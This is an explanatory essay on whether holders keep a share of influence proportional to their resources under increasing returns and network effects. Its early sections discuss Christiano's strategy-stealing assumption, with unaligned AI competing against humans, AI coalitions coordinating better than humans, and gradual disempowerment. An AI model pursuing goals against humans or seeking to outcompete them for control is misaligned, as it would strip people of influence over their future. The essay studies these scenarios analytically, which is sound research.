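# Increasing Returns to Scale and Network Effects as Threats to Proportional Influence

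## The claim that a group can keep its share of influence

Proportional influence means that a holder's fraction of influence over future outcomes equals its fraction of resources. A holder can be any person, firm, state or group that controls resources such as money, land or computing power. In the simplest case, dividends, the owner of a thousandth of a company's shares collects a thousandth of the payout, however large the other shareholders are. Much of economic life works differently. Under increasing returns to scale, a producer that doubles all its inputs more than doubles its output, so a large holder gets more from each unit of resources than a small one. Under network effects, a product or standard becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it, which favours whatever the largest group has already chosen. Where either force is strong, a holder with 1% of resources may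 end up with much less than 1% of the influence.

Economists developed these ideas to explain firms and markets. AI safety researchers came to proportional influence by asking whether people who start with most of the world's resources would keep most of the influence over the long-run future, even in competition with AI systems that pursue other goals. One argument that they would keep it relies on a premise called the strategy-stealing assumption.

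### Christiano's argument

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagined a world in which humans control 99% of resources and unaligned AI, whose goals differ from those of people, controls 1%. One might hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources would then go, on average, to things that humans like. The argument relies on symmetry. The humans can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then 99 of the 100 equal competitors are human.

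That argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible when its holder can decide later what to do with it. Money, for example, is much more flexible than a factory that can make only one product. Christiano specifies flexible influence because humans do not yet know what they want in the long run, while an AI might know from the start.

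The name comes from game theory, where a strategy-stealing argument shows that the second player in certain symmetric games cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could use the same strategy. A group can arrive at a plan as good as its rival's without watching the rival, by using whatever planning method the rival would have used.

Christiano finds the assumption most plausible for acquiring resources. An AI working for humans can follow the same business plan as an unaligned one and put the profits in a different bank account. Christiano also argues that present decisions hardly change how much there will eventually be to divide. Colonising space a few decades sooner matters little when astronomical events take millions of millennia, so, extinction aside, people mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences carries. Some strategies, however, are hard to copy. In a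 parliament with obscure rules, a manoeuvre may help one set of values when no equivalent exists for another. The disadvantaged side would then need the option of setting up a different parliament.

### Taylor's two theorems

Jessica Taylor originated the symmetry argument and gave it a mathematical form. In a unit-sum game, each of n players chooses an action, and the actions and an unknown fact about the environment determine each player's share of a prize. No share is negative, and the shares always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if the players' identities make no difference, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. A coalition is a set of players who plan together, and its policy is a probability distribution over its members' joint actions. If each player stands for one unit of resources, a coalition's fraction of the players equals its fraction of the resources.

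Theorem 2 is the one that supports Christiano's claim. Suppose a coalition has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, and knows the policy everyone else will follow. Then it can secure an expected share of at least (k − 1)/k, whatever the unknown fact is.

The proof treats all the outsiders as a single rival, which has at most 1/k of the players. The coalition divides into k − 1 groups, each the same size as the rival, and any members left over may do as they like. Each group draws its actions from the same probability distribution as the rival, independently of the others. Including the rival, there are k groups, and because the game is symmetric they all have the same expected share. Those shares cannot add up to more than 1, so the rival gets at most 1/k and the coalition keeps the rest. Setting k = 100 gives Christiano's case.

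This guarantee rises in steps. A coalition with 50% of the players is guaranteed 50% of the prize, but a coalition with 60% is guaranteed no more than that, because the next step requires two thirds. No strategy can close this gap in every game, as a five-player example from the discussion of Taylor's result shows. Each player picks red or blue. Everyone who picked the more popular colour pays 1, and those who picked the less popular colour split the money. Suppose two players form a coalition and pick one of each. If the other three all pick blue, four blue players pay the single red one, and the three lose 3 between them. Their best reply is to split as well, for example two blue and one red. Then the three blue players pay 1 each and the two red players receive 1.5 each, so the three-player side's total is −2 + 1.5 = −0.5. Adding 1 to every payoff and dividing by 5 turns this into a unit-sum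 game, in which 60% of the players get exactly 50% of the prize.

The same construction, with more players and more colours, shows that Taylor's bound cannot be improved at any step. A coalition with just under two thirds of the players may get no more than half. Rounding hardly matters for a large majority, though. If its rival has slightly more than 1% of the players, the majority loses about a hundredth of a percentage point.

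A more practical difficulty is that the coalition must be able to adapt its rival's policy to its own circumstances. What a group should do to gain resources depends on where it is and what it already has, so an "action" in the theorem has to mean something like a method for turning one's situation into a plan. Taylor left open how to infer such a method from another agent's behaviour.

According to Theorem 1, for any number of players and any ε above zero, there is a symmetric unit-sum game in which every coalition of more than half the players can get an expected share of at least 1 − ε. An example for ε = 1% is a game in which each player names a number from 1 to 100, and the players who named the most popular number split the prize equally, with ties going to the lower number. The majority can draw a number at random and all name it, which makes it the most popular. An outsider who has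 not seen the draw has a 1 in 100 chance of naming the same number, and would then get at most 2/n of the prize, where n is the number of players, because more than half the players are sharing it. There are fewer than n/2 outsiders, so together they can expect at most n/2 × 2/n × 1/100, or 1%. Allowing more numbers makes this share as small as desired.

So a coalition with 49% of the players may end up with under 1% of the prize, whatever strategy it uses. The game is contrived, and it shows only that a minority has no guarantee of keeping its share, not that minorities usually do badly. The result also depends on the majority keeping its number secret. If the outsiders learn the number, they name it too and collect their 49%. Taylor pointed out that a small coalition can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a secret draw by a large majority is hard to believe. Theorem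 2 avoids this problem because its groups need to coordinate only on the scale of the rival.

### Dividing and multiplying

A group with 99 units of resources can act as 99 groups of one unit, so it can copy what a group with one unit does, "but not the other way around". Christiano makes this point about people who prefer to work with others who share their values. That preference helps people with common values more than people with rarer ones.

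How much this matters depends on returns to scale. Let f(x) be the influence a group gains by using x units of resources together, and let λ be any number greater than 1. Returns are increasing if f(λx) > λf(x), constant if the two are equal, and decreasing if f(λx) < λf(x). Returns can also change with size, increasing up to some point and then levelling off.

Suppose each group receives influence in proportion to f(x) = x², where x is the number of units it holds. This function rises steeply and was chosen to make the arithmetic easy. A rival holds 1 unit as a single group, and the majority holds 99.

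| How the majority organises its 99 units | Majority's share of influence | Rival's share of influence |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 99 | 99.99% | 0.01% |
| 99 groups of 1 | 99% | 1% |
| 198 groups of 1/2 | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| 990 groups of 1/10 | 90.8% | 9.2% |

A majority keeps at least its proportional share, however steeply returns increase, as long as it can form groups as large as its rival. If it can unite completely, it gets more than that share. The rival cannot protect itself in the same way, because its share depends on how well the majority organises, and falls to a hundredth of the proportional level when the majority unites. Under decreasing returns, the majority can restore its share by splitting up. If f(x) were the square root of x, a majority acting as one block of 99 would get only 91%, but it could get back to 99% by splitting into groups of one.

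Christiano lists the majority's version of this problem as one way his assumption could fail. Some actors, especially AI systems, may have goals that are easy to write down and reason about, so they could agree on an explicit compromise and work as one highly efficient coalition. Humans with 99% of resources might be unable to form 99 coalitions to match it. In his view, the damage is limited by how much more efficient a large coalition is and how good humans are at governing joint ventures. He thinks the available arrangements, such as lotteries that concentrate influence in one winner, are decent enough that this will not be a big problem.

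Theorem 2 guarantees nothing to a household, a medium-sized firm or a small country acting alone, yet people often apply the strategy-stealing idea to such small holders. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a list of research projects that follows up a paper of the same name on how humans could lose influence to AI step by step, puts the idea first among the prominent counterarguments that readers raised. In the readers' version, humans could keep pace with AIs much as savers keep pace with the economy by investing in index funds. This analogy assumes constant returns, because an index fund buys the companies in a market in proportion to their size and pays the same percentage on a hundred dollars as on a billion. It also depends on property rights continuing to protect human owners, and *Gradual Disempowerment* expects that by default they will not.

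Whether a small holder can keep its proportional share of influence therefore depends on the size at which returns stop increasing, an empirical fact that can't be deduced from symmetry. If returns increase only up to the size of a small firm, a holder of that size is at no disadvantage against a much larger one. If they continue increasing up to the size of the world economy, every holder except the largest is at a disadvantage.

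### How far the assumption holds

Christiano says that strategy-stealing "isn't really true", but he treats it as a good enough approximation to act on and as a default against which to look for failures. He thinks the most important failure is AI that humans cannot align at all. Besides this and unequal ability to coordinate, he lists drift in values between generations, institutions that pursue their own ends, humans' physical fragility and openness to manipulation, values that are easier to argue for than others, threats in bargaining, recklessness about destroying the world, odd effects of simulated civilisations, and the fact that people care about much besides the long-run future. He adds that a real majority can do more than copy a minority, since it can stop the minority from doing something harmful.

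Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the items on that list, raises a more basic objection, which is that Taylor's theorems assume a fixed total and the world does not have one. Dai illustrates this with a race between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win. Each values its own victory at 3 and a disaster in which both lose at 0. A also values a victory by B at 2, but B gets nothing from a victory by A. A moves first and can surrender, pass, or take a gamble with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of disaster. If A passes, B has the same three options, and if both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

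Solving the game backwards shows that B would gamble, since 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 from passing. A can therefore expect 1.8 from gambling and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing, but would get a certain 2 from surrendering, so A surrenders. A had every option B had, but A cares more about avoiding disaster, so copying B would be worse for A than surrendering. Christiano's own example of a bargaining threat has the same structure. In it, 1% of agents threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the other 99% have no use for such a threat.

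Defenders of the assumption reply that many contests are close enough to unit-sum for the approximation to be useful. Where one is not, they recommend identifying how it departs from unit-sum and estimating by how much. They argue that if humans had fully solved AI alignment, people who care about the long run would mostly be left with dividing cosmic resources, whose total is nearly fixed. Dai doubts even this, because rivals racing to settle space might use up many of the resources they are competing for. In Dai's toy model, two players each own half of one galaxy and spend from it to compete for a second. In equilibrium, each uses up half of what it started with, and they split the second galaxy evenly.

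That race destroys a quarter of the combined wealth, but each player still has half of what is left, so waste alone does not change their shares. In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes this kind of waste from the failure of strategy-stealing. When competition leaves everyone worse off, everyone has a reason to agree to stop. Strategy-stealing fails when some values are themselves a competitive advantage, and an agreement may then be impossible. His example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to expand and consume, and would burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Nobody who wanted to use the galaxy could match that speed. Carlsmith concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption may well be false in important ways.

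Increasing returns can leave a group with less than its proportional share of influence even when the total is fixed and every player wants the same prize and has the same options. The number-naming game behind Theorem 1 meets these conditions, with the same hundred options for each player, and the smaller side can still expect almost nothing.

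## How shares change when growth depends on size

A holder can use the resources it gains to gain more, as a firm does when it reinvests its profits. Small differences in returns then build up over time. Let x be a holder's resources, and suppose they grow according to

dx/dt = r·x^(1+a)

where r is a positive number measuring how efficiently the holder grows, and a describes how growth depends on size. Dividing by x gives the growth rate, r·x^a. If a = 0, every holder grows at the same rate r, like savers in the same index fund. If a is above 0, larger holders grow faster in percentage terms, and if a is below 0, they grow more slowly.

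If two holders have the same r and the first is larger, the ratio x₁/x₂ changes at a percentage rate equal to the difference between their growth rates, r(x₁^a − x₂^a). When a is above 0, this difference is positive, so the ratio rises and the shares diverge. When a = 0, the ratio stays constant. When a is below 0, the ratio falls towards 1 and the shares converge on equality. The smaller holder never overtakes the larger, because at equal size they would grow equally fast.

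Proportional influence therefore lasts only when a = 0, which economists call Gibrat's law. Convergence also breaks it, because large holders lose share to smaller ones, though a large holder can still protect itself by splitting up.

How much does a small departure from a = 0 matter? The growth rates of two holders differ by a factor of (x₁/x₂)^a, so it depends on how unequal they are. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry (2012), in *The monetary growth order*, applied the equation to money, with the general solution

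x(t) = (x₀^(−a) − a·r·t)^(−1/a)

where x₀ is the starting amount. At 5% interest, continuously compounded, any sum grows 148-fold in a century. With a = −0.05, one euro would grow 87-fold over the same period, a million euros 11.6-fold and a billion only 5.5-fold. With a = +0.01, the formula gives about 97 years for one euro to grow 148-fold and about 79 years for a billion. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry suggested that central banks use a slightly negative a to slow the growth of large fortunes. A billionaire could defeat much of this by opening a thousand accounts of a million euros each.

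### Two holders with 60 and 40

When a = 1, the solution is x₀/(1 − r·x₀·t), which becomes infinite at the blow-up time, 1/(r·x₀). A holder that starts with 60 reaches its blow-up time when a holder that starts with 40 is two thirds of the way to its own.

| Time, as a fraction of the leader's blow-up time | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 1/2 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
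| 3/4 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 9/10 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99/100 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The follower never loses anything in absolute terms. It nearly triples its resources while its share drops from 40% to 2%.

No real holder becomes infinitely large, so the increasing returns have to stop somewhere. Suppose they stop at a size S of at least 60, and every holder above S grows at the constant rate r·S. The leader reaches S first, and the follower gets there 1/(120r) later, whatever S is. By then the leader is e^(S/120) times as large as the follower, and the ratio stays fixed because both now grow at the same rate. The follower ends up with 27% of the total if S is 120 (twice the leader's starting size), 12% if S is 240, and less than 1% if S is 600. The follower's loss may be tolerable if increasing returns stop soon, but the final ratio grows exponentially with the size at which they stop.

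### The parallel with replicating molecules

Researchers on the origin of life use the same equation for molecules that copy themselves. Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1997), in *From Replicators to Reproducers*, argued that the first such molecules grew more slowly than exponentially, so several types survived together instead of one taking over. Growth slows because a new copy tends to stick to its template strand, and neither can be copied again until they separate. The more common a type is, the larger the share of its strands stuck in pairs. The first artificial system of this kind, which joined two three-base pieces of DNA into a six-base piece, grew at a rate proportional to the square root of its concentration, which corresponds to a = −1/2.

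Karev and Koonin (2013), in *Parabolic replicator dynamics and the principle of minimum Tsallis information gain*, give the usual names for the three outcomes: "survival of everybody" when a is below 0, survival of the fittest when a = 0, and "survival of the common" when a is above 0. "Fittest" here means having the highest efficiency r, which differs between types:

- When a = −1/2, the ratio of two types in the long run is the square of the ratio of their efficiencies. A type that is a tenth as efficient as its rival ends up a hundredth as common, but it persists.
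- When a = 0, the more efficient type's share approaches 100%, however rare it was at first and however small its advantage.
- When a = 1, the type with the larger product of efficiency and starting amount wins. The holder with 40 would need to be more than 1.5 times as efficient as the holder with 60, and a newcomer with 1 would need to be more than 60 times as efficient.

A newcomer with a better method can take over when a = 0, but may have no chance at higher values of a. *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network* (2017) calls this "survival of the first" and finds that it occurs whenever a is above 0.

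The equation lets every holder grow, but total influence over the future may be more or less fixed. For a below 0, Karev and Koonin proved that holding the total constant changes the speed of the process but not its final state. Their result extends to positive a because taking the same fraction from every holder preserves the ratios between them and multiplies all their growth rates by a common factor. The shares therefore pass through the same values at a different speed. With a = 1, the leader's share reaches 100% in finite time if the total can grow, but only approaches 100% if the total is fixed.

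The effect of diminishing returns on shares depends on whether a holder's growth slows with its own size or with the total size of all holders. In *Adaptive Dynamics of Parabolic Replicators*, Meszéna and Szathmáry (2001) compared molecules that inhibit only their own type with molecules that inhibit every type equally. Rare types have an advantage in the first case, but in the second, growth depends on the total population and all types slow down by the same factor, so rarity gives no relative advantage. Similarly, diminishing returns across a whole economy, such as those caused by a shortage of land, do not help small holders catch up.

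The same distinction applies to increasing returns. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if AI makes economic growth faster than exponential, a small initial lead would become proportionally larger even if all countries or companies were on the same growth trajectory. In their toy example, an economy has size e^(t²) at time t, and group A is one unit of time ahead of group B. A's economy is about 20 times as large as B's when B is at t = 1, and about 150 times as large when B is at t = 2.

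The arithmetic is right, and it doesn't require a power law, since the growth rate in this example rises only with the square root of the logarithm of size. But it assumes that each group's growth rate depends on its own size. If the leader's discoveries spread quickly and raise everyone's growth rate equally, the world economy can accelerate while every share stays the same. So faster-than-exponential growth in the total doesn't by itself show that leaders pull away. Whether they do depends on how much of the acceleration they can keep to themselves.

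### Adding chance

Urn models add chance, which the growth equation leaves out. In the Pólya urn, each colour stands for a holder and each ball for a unit of resources. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with one extra ball of the same colour, so a colour's chance of gaining the next unit equals its current share.

With 60 red and 40 black balls, red's share after the next draw is 61/101 with probability 0.6 and 60/101 with probability 0.4, which averages exactly 60%. The expected share stays at 60% after every later draw, but each run settles on a split that depends on luck. Pemantle (2007), in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, gives the final share's distribution as a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final split is equally likely.

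If red starts with 60 and black with 40, red's final share has a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. If they start with 6 and 4, the standard deviation is about 15 points, and black ends up ahead about a quarter of the time. Proportional reinforcement thus preserves a holder's share only on average, and the final share varies more when each win is large compared with what the holders already have.

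Later wins can also be larger than earlier ones. In *Time-dependent Pólya urn*, Sidorova (2018) studied urns in which the number of added balls changes over time and identified when one colour can end up with everything. In an extreme case, each draw doubles the number of balls in the urn. Red's expected share is still 60%, but red now has a 60% chance of ending up with everything and a 40% chance of ending up with nothing.

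A long period with the same leader is weak evidence of increasing returns. *A note on Pólya urns* (2025) proves that even when every colour receives equal additions, a colour that leads at the start has a positive probability of leading forever.

Increasing returns enter when a colour's chance of winning rises faster than its share. In *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023) let a colour with k balls win the next draw with probability proportional to some function F(k). Their example is competition between technologies such as electric and petrol cars, where past sales pay for charging stations and cheaper production. One colour wins all but finitely many draws, with probability one, exactly when the infinite sum

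1/F(1) + 1/F(2) + 1/F(3) + …

is finite for at least one colour. If F(k) = k^β, this happens when β is above 1. When β is below 1 and every colour has the same F, all colours approach equal shares regardless of where they started.

The sum matters because it is the average time a colour would take, starting from one ball, to collect infinitely many if each colour grew on its own independent clock. A colour with k balls waits a random time, averaging 1/F(k), before it gains another. The order in which the colours gain balls then has the same probabilities as the order of draws from the urn. If the sum is finite, some colour collects infinitely many balls in finite time. The first colour to do so gets there while the others still have finitely many, so from some point on, every draw is of that colour. (An exact tie has probability zero.) If the sum is infinite for every colour, none collects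 infinitely many balls in finite time, and every colour keeps being drawn. Reaching infinity in finite time is the same blow-up as in the growth equation, with β = 1 + a.

The function F(k) = k log k falls in a narrow range in between, where reinforcement rises faster than share but the sum of 1/F(k) is still infinite. Gottfried and Grosskinsky show that one colour's share then approaches 100%, while the others keep winning draws forever, but increasingly rarely. For a small holder, this differs only slightly from winning no more draws at all.

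With β above 1, the winner is random, but chance has little effect if the holders start out large. For β = 2 and 100 balls, a normal approximation that Gottfried and Grosskinsky cite gives a colour with 51 balls about a 64% chance of winning everything. The chance rises to about 96% with 55 balls and is almost 100% with 60. A holder with 40 balls almost certainly ends up with a negligible share, whereas in the Pólya urn it could expect to keep about 40%, give or take 5 points.

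*Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) reports that the losers often win a few late draws when the winner's advantage is already big, so they may take a while to notice that they are losing. A partial barrier between markets can help them more. *The phase transition for domination in two interacting urns with power reinforcement* (2026) considers two urns, each of which follows the combined contents with probability p and otherwise only its own. If p is small enough, each urn can keep a different winner, even though the strength of reinforcement is unchanged. This disproves a conjecture that any p above zero would produce a single winner across both urns.

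### Gaining resources and using them

Returns can also increase in using resources, not just in gaining them, but this does not compound. Wei Dai gives the example of a far-future civilisation disposing of entropy. Every useful activity produces entropy, roughly speaking waste heat, which has to go somewhere. A civilisation could radiate it into space, but a black hole is colder than interstellar space, and gets colder as it grows, so dumping entropy there takes less energy. A black hole's capacity to hold entropy, which Dai calls negentropy, rises with the square of its mass, so a civilisation that puts twice as much matter into one can do four times as much before running out of room.

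Holders with masses of 60 and 40 who each build their own black hole get capacities of 3,600 and 1,600, or 69% and 31% of the total. The smaller holder gets less than a proportional share, but the loss doesn't compound. If both later double their mass, the split is still 69 to 31, because greater capacity doesn't make a holder's mass grow faster.

The two holders also have a strong reason to share a single black hole, since a combined mass of 100 gives a capacity of 10,000 instead of 5,200. Dai proposes dividing this capacity by the Shapley value, which gives each participant its average contribution over all the orders in which they could have joined. The larger holder contributes 3,600 if it joins first and 10,000 − 1,600 = 8,400 if it joins second, for an average of 6,000. The smaller holder gets 4,000, so the shares are again proportional to mass. They are proportional here because capacity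 rises with the square of mass. If it rose with the cube, the same rule would give the smaller holder 42.4%. In both cases, whether the smaller holder receives its share depends on the larger holder accepting the rule.

A one-off threshold does not compound either, at least for holders that can clear it. Suppose entering an industry costs 10 and everyone grows at the same rate afterwards. Holders with 60 and 40 have 50 and 30 left, so their shares move to 62.5% and 37.5% and then stay there. A holder with 9 cannot enter, and if it has no comparable investment elsewhere, its share shrinks for as long as the others grow. But it would need only one more unit to enter, however large the others had become. When a is above 0, by contrast, the amount it needs to keep up rises as the largest holder grows.

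## Fixed costs, minimum efficient scale and indivisible projects

A fixed cost, such as the cost of designing a product, laying a railway line or training an AI model, stays the same however much a producer makes. Fixed costs are the simplest source of economies of scale, meaning a fall in cost per unit as output rises. If the fixed cost is 100 and each unit costs another 1 to make, the average cost of q units is 1 + 100/q. That is 2 at an output of 100, 1.1 at 1,000 and 1.01 at 10,000, so the first tenfold increase in output cuts the average cost by 45% and the second by only 8%.

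With a fixed cost of 100, a holder in this industry that spends x makes x − 100 units, or nothing if x is below 100. If one holder spends 200 and another spends 1,100, the smaller has 15.4% of the money but makes only 9.1% of the output. If both spent ten times as much, the smaller would make 14.8% of the output. A small holder's disadvantage therefore depends mostly on its size relative to the fixed cost. Once it spends many times the fixed cost, its share of output is close to its share of the money, even against a much larger competitor.

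A fixed annual cost has much the same effect as the earlier one-off entry fee of 10. Suppose resources earn 10% a year, but each holder must pay 1 a year to stay in business, so dx/dt = 0.1x − 1. The solution is x(t) = 10 + (x₀ − 10)·e^(0.1t). Holders that start with 60 and 40 again approach a ratio of 50 to 30, and one that starts with 9 runs out of money after 23 years.

### The six-tenths rule

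Large plants also tend to cost less to build per unit of capacity. Engineers often estimate the cost C₂ of a plant with capacity Q₂ from the known cost C₁ of a plant with capacity Q₁, using the formula

C₂/C₁ = (Q₂/Q₁)^E

The exponent E is usually between 0.6 and 0.75, according to Process Engineering's *COST/CAPACITY RELATIONSHIPS from first principles* (2000). Under the six-tenths rule, where E = 0.6, doubling capacity multiplies capital cost by 2^0.6, or about 1.52, so capital cost per unit of capacity falls by about a quarter.

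Larger tanks can cost less per unit of capacity because of their geometry. A tank's cost depends roughly on the area of its walls, and its capacity depends on its volume. Doubling every length multiplies the area by 4 and the volume by 8, so area grows as volume to the power of two thirds, as AIChE's *Applying Scaling Laws in Process Engineering* explains. This assumes that the walls stay equally thick. A vessel for high-pressure gas needs walls that thicken in proportion to its radius, so the amount of metal grows as fast as the volume and the saving disappears.

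Exponents also differ between industries. *Plant size*, a study of plants that make ethanol from grain, estimates an exponent of 0.836, and some of its estimates suggest that unit costs start rising again at large sizes. The table shows how each exponent affects a builder with a tenth of a rival's money.

| Exponent E | Fall in capital cost per unit when capacity doubles | Capacity that a tenth of the money builds |
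|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 24% | 2.2% |
| 0.75 | 16% | 4.6% |
| 0.836 (ethanol) | 11% | 6.4% |
| 1 (no economies of scale) | 0% | 10% |

These figures exaggerate the small builder's handicap because they leave out raw materials and fuel, which usually cost about the same per unit in plants of any size. They are also calculated as if the rival put all its money into one plant.

### Estimating where the savings stop

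Minimum efficient scale is the smallest size at which cost per unit stops falling noticeably. In the fixed-cost example, average cost never stops falling, so the threshold depends on what counts as noticeable. If a producer counts as efficient once its average cost is within 5% of the lowest possible, minimum efficient scale is 2,000 units.

Economists have three main ways of estimating minimum efficient scale. One is the engineering study, in which specialists work out what plants of different sizes would cost to build and run. This isolates the effect of size, but it may miss the difficulty of managing a large organisation. In one such study, David Tarr estimated the minimum efficient scale of a conventional steel mill at 6 million tons a year, between 5% and 10% of US steel production.

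Stigler's (1958) *The Economies of Scale* introduced the survivor method, which needs no cost data. An economist sorts plants or firms into size classes and follows each class's share of the industry's output over time. If a class gains share, its size is presumably efficient; if it loses share, presumably not. In a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, Rogers applied the method to steel mills with capacities above 1 million tons and got results consistent with Tarr's estimate of 6 million tons. The agreement is reassuring because two such different methods rarely share the same errors. However, the estimate applies only to conventional mills. Mills that melt scrap in electric furnaces can compete at a much smaller size, so a new technology can lower the threshold for everyone.

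A size class can also gain share through market power or cheap labour. This is a flaw when measuring productive efficiency but less of one when measuring influence, because any advantage that helps large firms last is relevant to their influence.

The remaining method is to fit a cost function, an equation that relates firms' actual costs to their output and the prices they pay for inputs. Electricity generation is the classic case, because many US firms of very different sizes produced the same good and reported their accounts to a regulator.

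### Electricity generation in the United States

Laurits Christensen and William Greene, in *Economies of Scale in U.S. Electric Power Generation* (1976), compared the generating costs of US power companies in 1955 and 1970. They used a translog cost function, which in simplified form is

ln C = a + b·ln Q + c·(ln Q)² + terms for the prices of fuel, labour and capital

where C is total cost and Q is output. A 1% rise in output raises cost by about b + 2c·ln Q per cent. While that number is below 1, average cost falls as the firm grows. Because the number can change with Q, the data can reveal a size at which it reaches 1 and the economies run out.

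Christensen and Greene found that in 1955 nearly every US electricity firm could have cut its average cost by growing. By 1970, firms on the flat part of the cost curve generated most of the electricity. The curve flattened at 19.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or about 3,800 megawatts of capacity. The country generated roughly 1,500 billion kilowatt-hours in 1970, so a firm needed a little over 1% of national output to reach that scale. Its share of a regional market could be much larger.

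Huettner and Landon (1978), in *Electric Utilities*, argued that even this figure was probably too high. Christensen and Greene had treated the separate companies within a holding company as one firm, which should shift the curve towards larger sizes. They had also left out transmission, distribution and other costs that made up half the total, and had not controlled for differences in how fully firms used their capacity. Huettner and Landon's own regressions covered 74 utilities in 1971 that relied mainly on coal, oil and gas. Production cost per kilowatt-hour was U-shaped, with a minimum between about 1,400 and 1,900 megawatts based on their coefficients. They acknowledged a weakness in their method, which restricts how firms can substitute one input for another. The two studies' estimates of the efficient size differ by a factor of two or more, but both are sizes that many companies could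 reach.

Later data support that conclusion. *Economies of Scale and Vertical Integration in the Investor-Owned Electric Utility Industry* (Thompson, Hovde and colleagues, 1996) studied the major privately owned utilities between 1977 and 1992 and found that about 75% of output came from firms whose average generating cost was constant or rising with size. *Returns to scale in electricity generation* (Bernstein and Parmeter, 2019) replicated two influential studies with more flexible statistics and newer data, and found that returns to scale had declined between 1955 and 1996. The usual explanation is that engineers had exhausted the fuel-efficiency gains from larger plants by the mid-1970s.

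In electricity delivery, by contrast, Thompson and colleagues found that a utility could cut its average cost significantly by selling more power to the same customers over the same wires, but not if its territory and customer base grew in proportion to sales. Two competing networks on one street would each carry half the load at a higher cost per unit. An efficient small generator may therefore have to rely on a single local network to reach its customers.

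Most industries are more like generation than like the wires. In a passage quoted in Pollock's *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* (2005), Scherer and Ross concluded from a 1990 review of the evidence that firms of widely different sizes are about equally efficient, and that US manufacturing is considerably more concentrated than economies of scale require. If that is right, production costs alone would not stop most industries from having several efficient holders, and the largest firms must owe some of their size to other causes, perhaps market power or, as in the urn models, luck.

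### Projects that cannot be divided

An indivisible project yields nothing unless a holder commits a threshold amount T to it. If each project costs T and yields the same payoff, a holder with resources x can complete x/T projects, rounded down. With T = 50, a holder with 60 completes one project and a holder with 40 completes none. With T = 10, they complete six and four, so their influence is proportional to their resources. The amount left over is less than T, so a holder with at least ten times the threshold leaves less than a tenth of its resources idle.

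A factory for the most advanced computer chips has one of the highest thresholds in any industry. In 2026, a plant for "2-nanometre" chips, the industry's name for its newest generation, costs $25 billion to $35 billion to build and equip, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC commits another $100 billion to Arizona* (2026). That buys the capacity to process about 20,000 wafers a month, the silicon discs from which chips are cut. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, plans to invest $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026, about the price of two such plants. Its rivals at this level are Intel and Samsung, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* (2026), so there are three established firms in the world.

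If the six-tenths rule applied, a holder with $3 billion, a tenth of the cost of a $30 billion plant, could build a plant that processes about 430 wafers a month, rather than the 2,000 that would be a tenth of the large plant's capacity. Over ten years at full capacity, the smaller plant's building and equipment would cost about $58,000 per wafer, compared with $12,500 in the large plant.

In practice, $3 billion would probably not build a working plant of any size. A production line needs at least one of every type of machine, however few wafers pass through it. The firm also has to develop a manufacturing process with a tolerable defect rate, which costs about as much for a small plant as for a large one.

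Rapidus, a government-backed Japanese company, shows how hard this is even with far more money. *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* (James, 2026) describes it as the first new leading-edge chipmaker in decades. By July 2026 it had one factory and a working prototype transistor. In November, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company was having trouble combining its transistors into working memory cells, which put its plan for mass production in 2027 at risk.

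### Buying the product instead

A holder that cannot build a chip factory can still buy wafers from one. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design chips and pay TSMC to make them. *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus to offer lower wafer pricing than TSMC* (Shilov, 2026) reports that Rapidus plans to undercut TSMC by charging around $20,000 per wafer. At that price, $3 billion buys 150,000 wafers, more than seven months' output from a $30 billion plant, and $30 million buys 1,500. Buyers therefore get wafers roughly in proportion to their money, even though the factory itself is indivisible. Each buyer still has to pay for designing its chip, but that costs far less than building a factory.

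This remedy depends on the seller, and market power is the mildest way it can fail. TSMC's gross margin reached a record 67.7% in the second quarter of 2026, so customers paid about three times the direct cost of production. Some of that margin covers research and other fixed costs. A markup takes the same fraction of every buyer's spending. Unless large customers negotiate discounts, small buyers keep their shares relative to large ones, and the seller gains relative to all of them.

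A refusal to sell does much more damage than a higher price. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Akimitsu (2026) measured concentration in each layer of the AI supply chain. One firm does close to 90% of the advanced packaging that joins processors and memory into a single unit for AI chips, and another makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. Akimitsu argues that a higher price for such an input barely raises the cost of the final product, because the input is only a small part of that cost. The greater danger is losing the supply, for example through export controls. Shortages can have a similar effect without hostile intent. According to Tom's Hardware, packaging capacity was limiting AI chip production in July 2026. When a seller rations its output, a small customer may be unable to buy its proportional share at the listed price.

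A company that sells manufacturing capacity may also compete with its customers. Intel, unlike TSMC, sells chips of its own design. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reports that Intel is moving to make 80–90% of the main processing components for its Nova Lake chips in its own factories. A company that designed competing processors and paid Intel to make them would depend on a competitor with a reason to serve itself first.

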